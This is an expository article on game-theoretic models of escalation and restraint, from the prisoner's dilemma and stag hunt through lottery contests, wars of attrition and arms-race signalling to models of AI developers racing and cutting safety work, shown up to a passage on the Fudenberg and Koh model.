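# Escalation and restraint in contests where everyone does best if everyone holds back

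## The kind of contest in question

In economics and game theory, a contest is a situation in which competitors spend effort or money, or give up safety, to improve their chance of winning a prize. Elections, lawsuits, wars, sports leagues and patent races are all contests. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024) adds that competitors can't recover what they put in. The side that loses a lawsuit, for example, has still paid its lawyers.

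In some contests, each competitor gains by escalating, but all of them would do better if they all showed restraint. Escalation means spending or risking more in response to what rivals do or are expected to do. Restraint means spending or risking less than would best serve one's immediate interest.

### A game with four outcomes

Two players with one decision each are enough to show the problem. Each chooses to restrain or escalate without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are those that Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, called his canonical version. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

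| | Other player restrains | Other player escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Escalate | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player restrains, escalating gives a player 5 and restraint gives 3. If the other player escalates, escalating gives 1 and restraint gives 0. A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Here escalation is the best reply to either choice, so a player does not have to guess the other's move or even know the other's payoffs. The other player faces the same payoffs and reaches the same conclusion, so both escalate and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining.

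This contest is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by escalating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both hold back than if both escalate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, tried it out on two colleagues in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story that gave the game its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two bank robbers in separate cells who can each stay silent (restraint) or confess (escalation). If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge.

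Joint escalation is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) required each player's strategy to be optimal against the others' strategies, and he assumed that players act without collaboration or communication. When both players escalate, each receives 1. A player who alone switches to restraint receives 0, so neither switches, even though each would receive 3 if both did.

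The best joint play is the combination of choices that gives the competitors the highest total payoff. In this game it is joint restraint, which yields a total of 6, compared with 5 when one player escalates alone and 2 when both escalate. Hofstadter requires the total for joint restraint to exceed the total for lone escalation. If a lone escalator received 7, two players who met repeatedly could take turns escalating alone and average 3.5 each, more than the 3 each would get from steady restraint.

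### One number changed

If the payoff for escalating alone drops from 5 to 2 and the other numbers stay the same, escalation is still the best reply to escalation (1 against 0), but the best reply to restraint is now restraint (3 against 2). The game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, one where both players hold back and get 3 each, and one where both escalate and get 1 each. Both players prefer the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which restraint gives the highest payoff if the others also hold back and a poor one if they do not. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any one of them can run off after smaller prey.

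Players can miss an outcome that all of them rank first if they doubt one another. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), a study of why states arm against one another, gives several reasons a hunter might doubt the others. Another hunter may misunderstand the situation, lack self-control when a rabbit runs past, or distrust some third hunter. Voicing such a suspicion makes matters worse, because it gives the others grounds to expect a desertion.

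The payoffs determine how much a player can doubt the other's restraint and still do better by holding back. The next table gives the average gain from escalating instead of holding back, for different beliefs about the other player.

| Chance that the other restrains | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1 | +1 |
| 50% | +1.5 | 0 |
| 100% | +2 | −1 |

In the stag hunt, a player should hold back if they think the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Other payoffs change this threshold. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a shared stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, so a hunter should go after the stag only if they are more than 75% sure that the partner will too. It is harder to be that sure of everyone in a larger group. If a single polluter can spoil a lake, and each of ten neighbours independently has a 50% chance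 of holding back, the chance that all ten do so is below one in a thousand.

Confidence has the opposite effect in the prisoner's dilemma, at least with these numbers. The surer a player is of the other's restraint, the more that player expects to gain by escalating. Reassurance cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once, so somebody has to change the payoffs. If an authority imposes a penalty of 3 on any player who escalates alone, the payoff for doing so falls from 5 to 2 and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which the players still need confidence in each other. If the authority instead imposes the penalty on every escalation, restraint becomes the best reply to either choice (3 against 2, and 0 against −2), and the players need to trust only the authority that collects the penalty.

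Jervis's list of what favours cooperation includes both changed payoffs and stronger expectations that the other side will cooperate. He gives most weight to the loss a player suffers by being the only one to hold back, a payoff of 0 in both games above. In the stag hunt, raising that payoff to 0.5 cuts the confidence a player needs that the other will hold back from a half to a third. The same change makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, since 1 is still more than 0.5. Jervis gives the example of the American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which was in effect a disagreement about that payoff. Opponents believed the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, whereas advocates believed a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

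Outside observers often find it hard to tell whether players are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because joint escalation looks the same in both. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson reasoned that Britain would gain a defensive advantage by building alone and would be much worse off if Russia built alone. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. He concluded that Britain should build, but he never considered the case in which neither side built, an omission that Jervis thinks strongly biased the analysis. That case is also needed to classify the game. Britain had the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma if it preferred building alone to having no railways at all, and those of a stag hunt if it preferred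 no railways.

Some game theorists, including Ken Binmore and Robert Sugden, object to any use of the prisoner's dilemma as a model of failed cooperation. They argue that joint restraint is not an equilibrium in that game, so the problem has no solution by construction, and that the stag hunt may be a better model where cooperation is difficult but possible. The objection is strongest when the players meet only once. When they expect to keep meeting indefinitely, a player can respond to an escalation in a later round, and Jervis holds that one can then analyse the prisoner's dilemma in much the same terms as the stag hunt.

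### Prizes and a sliding scale of effort

Most real contests offer more than two choices. A firm in a patent race decides how much to spend on research, and a party in an election how much to spend on its campaign. *An Introduction to Contests*, a chapter of a Cambridge University Press textbook, sets out the usual model, in which a contestant's expected payoff is

*pV − g*,

where *p* is the chance of winning, *V* the value of the prize and *g* the cost of the effort. The chance rises with one's own effort and falls with the efforts of others. In the form most popular with experimenters, a simple version of a model by the economist Gordon Tullock, it equals one's share of the total effort, as though every unit of spending bought one lottery ticket.

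If two contestants each spend 40 competing for a prize worth 100, each wins half the time and expects to gain 50 − 40 = 10. If both cut their spending to 10, they save 60 between them, and each still wins half the time but now expects to gain 40. Unequal contestants can also save without changing their odds, provided they cut spending by the same proportion. One who spends 60 against 20 wins 75% of the time, and still does at 30 against 10. If each side instead cut 10, leaving 50 against 10, the stronger contestant's chance would rise to 83%, and the weaker one would have good reason to refuse.

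Low spending is not stable, however. When both contestants spend 10, one who doubles to 20 raises the chance of winning from a half to two-thirds and the expected payoff from 40 to about 47, while the rival's expected payoff falls to about 23. The temptation is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here no single level of effort is best against every opponent. Against a rival who spends the full 100, for example, the best reply is to spend nothing. The level at which spending settles depends on the prize, the number of contestants and the role of luck, and finding it takes some calculation.

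Dissipation is the share of a prize's value that competitors use up in trying to win it. If two contestants compete for a prize worth 100, dissipation is 80% when they spend 40 each and 20% when they spend 10 each. The idea goes back to a 1967 paper by Tullock on the social cost of monopoly. He argued that economists underestimated that cost because they ignored how firms gain monopolies. Firms do so through litigation, bribery or favourable laws, he said, and the struggle uses up most of the profit. Alexander Graham Bell faced 600 lawsuits in securing his telephone patent, according to *An Introduction to Contests*.

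Effort may also change the prize. Research spending can improve the invention that firms are racing for. In the Luring Lottery, a magazine contest that Hofstadter describes in *Sanity and Survival* (1985), every extra entry made the prize smaller.

### Who counts as everyone

Holding back benefits all the competitors, but other people may lose by it. If the two robbers both stay silent, they do better and the prosecutor loses two convictions. Bidders who agree to keep their bids low save money at the auctioneer's expense. Firms that agree not to undercut one another earn more because their customers pay more, which is why most countries forbid such agreements. Contest organisers also often want competitors to try hard. A league can charge more for admission to a hard-fought season, and philanthropists offer prizes to encourage work.

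Hofstadter invited twenty friends to play the game against each of the nineteen others, with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 dollars that *Scientific American* would pay. If all twenty restrained, each would collect $57 and the magazine would owe $1,140. If all escalated, each would collect $19 and the magazine would owe $380. The best outcome for the friends as a group would therefore cost the magazine the most, three times as much as joint escalation.

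Restraint can also go too far for the competitors themselves. In Garrett Hardin's tragedy of the commons, herdsmen who share a pasture each gain by adding cattle, until overgrazing ruins it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a pristine pasture with no cattle isn't ideal either, and the herdsmen's combined gain is highest somewhere in between. Outsiders sometimes gain from restraint too, as people downstream do when factories agree to pollute less. Whether the competitors' best joint choice is good for society depends on what their effort produces and whom it harms.

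### AI developers and evaluators

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, compete for customers, investment and the advantage of being first, possibly at the expense of safety. AI evaluators, the people and organizations that test those models or check developers' safety practices, may compete too, for contracts and access to the models. It is an empirical question which of the games above is closest to each group's situation.

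Answering the question directly would require figures that companies rarely publish. Chowdhury and colleagues note that in wars, patent races and lobbying, an outsider can often see only who won, while data on costs and abilities tend to be proprietary. Researchers have therefore studied the question indirectly. Theorists work out what players with given payoffs would do, both in contests generally and in models of a race to build AI. Magazine competitions and pay-to-bid auctions, in which losing bidders also pay, show how people behaved when competing for real prizes, but researchers had little control over who took part or what participants understood. In the laboratory, experimenters set the payoffs and watch volunteers play. Newer experiments frame the choice as a technology race, and some replace the human players with language models. None of these players was a company deciding how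 fast to build AI, so any conclusion about developers or evaluators rests on an inference from how others behaved in similar games.

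## Why contests escalate and when restraint is stable in theory

Suppose two contestants compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If both spend 10, each can gain by spending more, and this remains true until both spend 25. At that point, one more unit would raise a contestant's chance from 50% to 26/51, which is worth 0.98 but costs 1.

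### Spending in a lottery contest

Economists call this a lottery contest, or a Tullock contest. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, traces the literature to Tullock's papers of 1967 and 1980 and one by Anne Krueger in 1974. If a contestant spends *x* and the others spend *Y* between them, the contestant's expected payoff is

*xV/(x + Y) − x*.

Each further unit of effort adds about *YV/(x + Y)²* to expected winnings, so a contestant should keep spending until that figure falls to 1. When all *n* contestants spend the same, *Y* equals *(n − 1)x*, and the condition becomes

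*x = (n − 1)V/n²*.

Two contestants competing for a prize of 100 spend 25 each, or 50 in total, and each expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25. Five contestants spend 16 each, or 80 in total, and each expects to gain only 20 − 16 = 4. If everyone spent 1 instead, each contestant's odds of winning would be the same, but each would expect to gain 49 with two contestants and 19 with five.

Sheremeta (2014), in *Behavior in Contests*, points out that contestants do best jointly by spending nothing and leaving the prize to chance. Total restraint is also very fragile, because a contestant who spends a single penny when nobody else spends anything wins outright. The equilibrium is unique, so greater trust could not move the contestants to another one with lower spending, as it could in a stag hunt.

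Fear of a rival's spending doesn't push rational contestants above this level either. The best reply to a total of *Y* is *√(YV) − Y*, which comes to about 22 against a rival who spends 10, 25 against 25 and 23 against 40. It never exceeds a quarter of the prize. With two contestants, a player who expects the rival to spend anything other than 25 therefore does best to spend less than 25. In a larger contest, a player can do best to spend more when rivals cut back. If four of five contestants cut their combined spending from 64 to 25, the fifth does best to raise theirs from 16 to 25.

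Unequal contestants spend less than equal ones. If one contestant's effort counts for half as much as the other's, each spends 22 in equilibrium, and if it counts for a tenth as much, each spends about 8. The weaker side spends less because it has little hope of winning, and the stronger side spends less because it has little need to try. Spending should therefore be heaviest in close contests.

All this assumes that contestants judge their chances correctly. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, suppose instead that everyone overrates the effect of their own effort by some factor. In the simple lottery contest with a factor of 2, two contestants spend 22 each, a little less than if they judged correctly. Five contestants also spend 22 each, up from 16, and their total of 111 exceeds the value of the prize. Each of the five thinks their chance of winning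 is one in three, when it is one in five.

The effect reverses because extra effort raises the perceived chance of winning only a little for a contestant who already expects to win, and more for one who expects to lose. Volunteers in laboratory contests usually spend more than the equilibrium amount, and Santos-Pinto and Sekeris conclude that overconfidence can't explain this in two-player contests. An earlier model by Ludwig and colleagues gave the opposite result for two players because it treated overconfidence as underestimating the cost of effort. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris reply that entrepreneurs and political leaders typically know what effort costs but misjudge their chances of winning.

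### When the highest effort always wins

Luck matters a lot in a lottery contest, but we can change how much by raising each contestant's effort to a power *r* before calculating the shares. With two contestants and a prize of 100, each spends 25 when *r* = 1, as found above. When *r* = 0.5, effort matters less and each spends 12.5.

Economists disagreed about how much contestants could waste at higher values of *r*. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* sets out the two positions they had reached by the end of the 1970s. Richard Posner held that contestants together spend exactly what the prize is worth, because any profit left over would attract new entrants. Total spending in the lottery contest approaches this level as the number of contestants grows, reaching 90 with ten contestants and 99 with a hundred. Tullock held that spending would exceed the prize once *r*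 was greater than *n/(n − 1)*, which is 2 for two contestants.

With *r* = 3, Tullock's method gives 75 each, or 150 in total. But each contestant would then lose 25 on average and would do better to spend nothing, so these efforts are not a Nash equilibrium. Rational contestants who know their chances may sometimes spend more than the prize, but not on average.

If *r* grows without limit, the contestant with the highest effort wins for certain. This is an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid and the highest bidder takes the prize. Neither bidder can settle on a fixed bid. If one always bid 40, the other would bid slightly more, and if one always bid 100, the other would bid nothing, so a much lower bid would have won.

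In equilibrium, two bidders therefore choose their bids at random, with every amount between 0 and 100 equally likely. A bid of 30 then wins 30% of the time, so it earns back its cost of 30 on average. Every other bid in the range also breaks even on average, so neither bidder has a reason to change. The average bid is 50, so together they spend 100 on average, the full value of the prize. In half of all such auctions, they spend more than the prize is worth. The winner pays 67 on average and gains 33, while the loser pays 33 on average and gets nothing.

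An advantage for one side reduces the waste here too. If the prize is worth 100 to one bidder and 50 to the other, the weaker bidder stays out half the time, and their combined bids fall to an average of 37.5.

### Waiting for the other to quit

In 1974 the biologist John Maynard Smith described a war of attrition in which two animals display at each other until one gives up. The animal that holds out longer wins the prize, but both lose more the longer the contest lasts. The winner's losses stop when the loser quits, whereas the winner of an all-pay auction pays their full bid.

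Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each minute costs each side 1. Staying another minute is worth the cost if the rival has at least a 1% chance of quitting during it. In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each has about a 1% chance of quitting in any given minute, which leaves the other indifferent between staying and leaving. The contest lasts 50 minutes on average, so the two sides' combined costs average 100, the full value of the prize.

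Contestants can't recover what they have already spent, so someone who has waited 100 minutes faces the same choice as someone who has just arrived. Even with perfectly rational players, about 14% of such contests go on until each side has spent more than the prize is worth. Players of the dollar auction, in which the two highest bidders both pay, are in a similar position.

The war of attrition also has equilibria without any fighting. If both sides expect one of them to persist, the other should quit at once. An obvious difference between them, such as which was there first, might settle which one persists. This kind of restraint avoids the losses from fighting, but one side gets the entire prize.

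| Two contestants, prize of 100 | Average total spending | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| Both spend 1, equal odds | 2 | 49 |
| Lottery contest | 50 | 25 |
| All-pay auction | 100 | 0 |
| War of attrition, both behaving alike | 100 | 0 |

### How much trust restraint needs

In none of these equilibria do both sides hold back and keep an equal chance of the prize. That can last if the payoffs are those of a stag hunt, where holding back is the best reply to a rival who holds back. Let *R* be the payoff when both restrain, *T* the payoff for escalating alone, *S* for restraining alone, and *P* when both escalate. If a player thinks the other will restrain with probability *p*, restraint pays at least as much as escalation when

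*pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P*,

which rearranges to

*p ≥ (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S))*.

*P − S* is what a player loses by holding back when the rival escalates, and *R − T* is what a player loses by escalating when the rival holds back. The two losses are equal in the stag hunt above, so its threshold is 50%. If the first loss is ten times the second, a player needs to be 91% sure that the rival will hold back before doing the same, even though both players still prefer joint restraint to every other outcome.

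Jervis gives an example of how to lower this threshold. A proposal in the 1970s would have guaranteed white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. Jervis assumes that all of them were willing to stay if most others did, but that nobody wanted to be among the last to leave in a mass departure, when property would fetch little. The guarantee would have made them more likely to stay because it reduced the loss from leaving late.

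With several rivals, a player may need all of them to hold back. Suppose there are five, and restraint pays off only if the chance that all five hold back is at least 60%. A player who is 90% sure of each, independently, has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five will, and should escalate. With ten rivals the chance drops to 35%, and the player would have to be about 95% sure of each to reach 60%.

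That calculation assumes that restraint is worthwhile only if all five rivals hold back. If it is still worthwhile when one of them escalates, the same 90% confidence in each rival gives a 92% chance of a good enough result. The calculation also assumes that the rivals decide independently. If all five would respond in the same way to the same news, the chance that they all hold back stays near 90%. The extreme case is superrationality, Hofstadter's idea that identical reasoners should all make the same choice.

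### Meeting again

Restraint can also last in a prisoner's dilemma if the players keep meeting. Suppose each player holds back until the other escalates, and then escalates for ever. Let *w* be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one. It covers both patience and the chance of a next round, so a player who discounts the future by 10% a round and sees a 60% chance of meeting again has a *w* of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

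Holding back for ever is worth *R/(1 − w)*. Escalating now brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T + wP/(1 − w)*. Restraint is at least as good when

*w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)*.

For the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A player with a weight of 0.9 gets 30 by holding back and 14 by escalating, while a player with a weight of 0.3 gets 4.3 and 5.4 respectively.

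A weight above 0.5 makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because players who expect each other to escalate in every round still have no reason to hold back. Each player must also trust the other to follow the rule, and comparing the rule with constant escalation shows how confident the player must be.

| Weight on the next round | Confidence needed that the other follows the rule |
|---|---|
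| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

The repeated game thus becomes a kind of stag hunt. When players put great weight on the future, a player risks little by trying restraint. If the rival escalates, the player loses 1 in the first round and then escalates too.

The rule depends on players seeing what the others did. If a rival notices only half of escalations, the weight needed rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and if it notices a quarter, to 0.8. False alarms can also end cooperation. If there is a 5% chance in each round that someone mistakes restraint for escalation, cooperation lasts 20 rounds on average, and then both players escalate forever, even though neither meant to start.

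Players can lose less from such mistakes by punishing for a few rounds and then returning to restraint, but shorter punishments deter less. One round is never enough at these payoffs, because the escalator gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next round, which counts for less. Two rounds are enough if the weight is at least 0.62.

Restraint also breaks down if both players know which round is the last. In a ten-round contest, nobody can punish an escalation in the tenth round, so both players escalate then. Since they will do so whatever happens earlier, neither has anything to lose by escalating in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. A round with unusually high stakes can also end restraint. If escalating alone would yield 20 just this once, a player needs a weight of at least 0.89 to hold back.

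Jervis suggests breaking a large transaction into many small ones. Each side can then check what the other did before going on, and neither gains or loses much from a single betrayal. Inspection also helps by giving warning, but it can't show what a rival will want in the future, and Jervis notes that leaders can't bind their successors.

### The security dilemma

So far both sides have agreed on which moves count as restraint and which as escalation, but in international politics they often don't. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. Britain before the First World War needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

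Governments may not see that their own precautions look threatening. When the Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, argued that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear it. On this view, a rival who objects has shown hostile intent. But a frightened rival would object too, and a government that arms in response will frighten it further.

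Whether such a spiral keeps growing depends partly on whether attack or defense is easier. If each state can restore its security by spending 50 cents for every extra dollar its rival spends, a one-dollar increase leads to responses of 50 cents, 25 cents and so on, and their combined spending rises by $2, including the first dollar. If each state instead needs $1.20 to offset each extra dollar, every response is larger than the last, and spending grows until something else stops it.

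Jervis also asks whether a state can tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. The answers to the two questions combine to give four possible situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive preparations look alike | Most dangerous, since even peaceful states arm for attack | A security dilemma, but states can often all be safe |
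| Offensive and defensive preparations look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | Most stable |

Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous case, although the powers had avoided war in several earlier crises. Much of the danger came from leaders' belief that an attacker would win quickly. The war soon showed that trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. If both sides had known this, Jervis argues, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory.

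Technology can also make the number of weapons one side needs independent of how many the other has. Land-based missiles can destroy other land-based missiles, so each side has to consider the other's numbers. Submarine-based missiles are of little use against other submarines. If both sides rely on submarine-based missiles and think that being able to retaliate is enough, each can decide how many it needs without regard to the other.

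Awareness of the dilemma can mislead leaders. British leaders in the 1930s believed Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views on how the First World War began. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but Jervis says it helped destroy Europe.

### How a small doubt spreads

Jervis attributed the spiral partly to leaders who didn't understand it. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show that leaders who understand it perfectly can still end up in it. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each receives the following payoff.

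| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0 | −*d* |
| Build | *µ − c* | −*c* |

Here *c* is the cost of building, *µ* is the gain from having the weapon alone, and *d* is the loss from being the only one without it. A government whose cost lies between *µ* and *d* is in a stag hunt and would like both sides to refrain. A government whose cost is below *µ* builds no matter what the rival does. Each government knows its own cost but not its rival's. The cost may reflect something other than money, such as how strongly a leader would prefer to spend on relieving poverty.

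For example, suppose *d* is 12, *µ* is 0.5, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Only 5% of governments have costs below 0.5 and always build. The other 95% prefer that nobody builds.

A government with a cost of 1 would lose 0.5 by building against a rival that was certain to refrain. But it faces at least a 5% chance that its rival will build, and the risk of losing 12 if it refrains makes building the better choice. This is true for every government with a cost up to about 1.08, so at least 11% will build. That higher chance of facing a rival that builds gives more governments a reason to build. Repeating the calculation raises the share to 17%, 25%, 34%, 44%, 55%, 69%, 84% and then 100%. Both governments therefore build, although there is a 90% chance that both would have preferred mutual restraint.

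Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens whenever, for every possible value of *c*, the share of governments with costs below *c*, multiplied by *d*, is at least *c*. They call this the multiplier condition. If it holds, the result is the same whether the share of governments that always build is one in a thousand or one in a million.

The chain reaction depends as much on how costs are distributed as on the few governments that always build. Suppose 5% always build and nearly all the rest have costs above 5. A government with a cost of 5 builds only if it sees at least a 39% chance that its rival will, so the 5% lead almost no others to build and the process stops. An earlier model by Andrew Kydd had no chain reaction for the same reason, because its states were either greedy or wanted only security. The chain reaction also requires each side to be unsure of the other's cost. If everyone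 knows one side's cost, and it isn't close to *µ*, both can refrain unless the other side is one of the few that always build.

### When talk helps

The usual argument that rational rivals will negotiate their way out of escalation assumes complete information and no limits on side payments, as Baliga and Sjöström (2013) note in *Bargaining and War*, a review of formal models. In their arms race model, governments lack complete information and nobody can enforce a treaty, so they can only talk. Every government, peaceful or aggressive, wants its rival not to arm, so each has a reason to sound peaceful. If they all say the same thing, none of them learns anything about its rival from talking.

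Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find an equilibrium in which talk is informative. Before deciding, each government sends one of two messages, Hawk or Dove. Those with the lowest costs say Dove and then build. Those with slightly higher costs say Hawk. The large remainder, with the highest costs, say Dove and refrain if the rival says Dove too. If both say Hawk, both refrain, since each has shown that it isn't among those that always build. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both build.

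A fairly tough government reveals itself by saying Hawk because it cares most about matching its rival. After saying Hawk it always knows what the rival will do, whereas after saying Dove it would have to guess. The most aggressive governments will build whatever the rival does, so they say Dove to get the best chance of an unarmed rival. Because the fairly tough governments have said Hawk, the governments that said Dove have a gap in their range of costs, which stops the chain reaction.

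In the numerical example, the chance that both sides refrain rises from zero to about 43% with this kind of talk. If only one government in a thousand always builds, the chance is about 85%, and it approaches certainty as such governments become rarer. But there is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore what they hear. A simpler arrangement, in which all the tougher governments say Hawk and all the milder ones say Dove, ends in an arms race every time.

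Even when talk succeeds, a government that sincerely says Dove will sometimes be exploited by one that says it insincerely. Baliga and Sjöström show that no form of costless talk can prevent this without making an arms race certain. They compare the insincere message to the 1935 naval accord, in which Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's. Hitler did not intend to respect the accord. Both sides may have been sincere in the 1963 test ban treaty. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because nobody can observe the governments' costs.

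Talk also promotes restraint only when the contest is a stag hunt. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players will escalate whatever they hear. Baliga and Sjöström warn that a decision to go to war may be a prisoner's dilemma if striking first brings a large advantage, in which case the problem is deterring an attack rather than reassuring a nervous rival.

Toughness can also deter a rival. If joint escalation is the worst outcome for both sides, the game is called Chicken, and a player who expects the other to escalate should back down. Each side therefore gains by convincing the other that it won't back down, and a message of restraint may invite the rival to push harder. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) finds in a bargaining model that one side's aggression encourages the other's when conflict does little harm and the first mover has a large advantage,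 and discourages it otherwise.

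## Models of a race to build AI

A contestant who spends money bears the whole expense. A developer that skips safety work to gain speed also endangers its rivals and people outside the race, and it loses nothing itself unless something goes wrong. A bidder can always avoid a loss by bidding nothing, but a developer that stays out of a race still suffers if somebody else's system causes a disaster.

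Suppose two equal developers compete for a prize worth 100. Cutting safety raises a developer's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, lowers its rival's by the same amount, and adds a 5% chance of a disaster in which each loses *L*. The table shows a developer's expected payoff.

| | Rival keeps safety | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Keep safety | 50 | 30 − 0.05*L* |
| Cut safety | 70 − 0.05*L* | 50 − 0.1*L* |

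In both columns, cutting safety raises a developer's expected winnings by 20 and its expected loss from disaster by 0.05*L*, so each developer cuts whenever *L* is below 400. But if both cut, each still has a 50% chance of winning, and there is now a 10% risk of disaster, so for any *L* above zero both would prefer that neither cut. With *L* at 300, for example, each gets 50 if both are careful and 20 if both cut. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *L* is between 0 and 400. Above 400, both keep safety without needing to trust each other.

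Losses to anyone other than the developers don't affect the result. If each developer lost 300 in a disaster and the rest of the world lost a million, both developers would still cut safety.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

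When *µ* is 2 and enmity is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge raises the danger because teams can then tell when a risk is worth taking. Suppose both teams can see that the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader runs at a safety level of 0.8, the follower can draw level by dropping to 0.5. At an enmity of 1, the follower gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it would rather take a 50% chance of success. The leader has to keep cutting until the follower can no longer catch up, which happens at a safety level of 0.3 and means a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that know nothing can't tell a close race from a lopsided one, so with two teams a small cut isn't worth the risk on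 average.

Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. Close races are usually more common than races where every team is weak, so the risk is usually higher when teams know everybody's capability. This order can reverse when capability matters little and enmity is low. With two teams and both *µ* and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability, 67% if they know everybody's, and 50% if they know nobody's, including their own.

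Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model. Halving it in the two-team race above cuts the 33% risk to 19% and the 42% risk to 23%. Extra teams usually add risk, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At *µ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, since the best of five teams is rarely weak.

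The model's main weakness is that every team chooses only once, so no team can respond when a rival slows down. Its result about the danger of information applies only to knowledge of capabilities, so it doesn't show that inspecting a rival's safety practices would be dangerous.

### When developers can respond

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) cite a 2020 model by Han and colleagues as one in which the advantage of moving first makes unsafe development attractive. Besides running an experiment, they compare strategies related to those in that model. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then respond to the rival's last move. A longer race gives developers time to react.

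The worked example shows why the length of the race matters to a conditional strategy. Let the two developers compete again with each new generation of AI, and let each keep safety until the other cuts, then cut for ever. By the formula for repeated games in the previous section, this is stable if the weight on the next round is at least

*(400 − L)/(400 + L)*.

The weight must be at least 0.6 when *L* is 100, but only at least 0.14 when *L* is 300. If a single system will settle the race, there is no next round and the weight is close to zero. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes a similar point about very rapid progress, which could make development more like a game that companies play only once. The calculation favors restraint in one respect, because it assumes that the developers survive a disaster and carry on.

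*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each advance at any speed up to 1 and change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1. There is no risk while the leading firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

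If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by *(1 − g)(α − β)*. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, *(1 − g)α*, because the rival's advance hurts it and it makes none of its own. These two figures divide the outcomes into three ranges. With *g* at 0.5, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the figures are 0.5 and 1.

| Rate of disaster beyond the safe level | What can last |
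|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The middle range resembles a stag hunt, and stronger rivalry widens it. As *β* approaches *α*, firms gain mainly at each other's expense, so even a small risk makes both prefer pacing. But a firm whose rival always races has the same reason to race as before.

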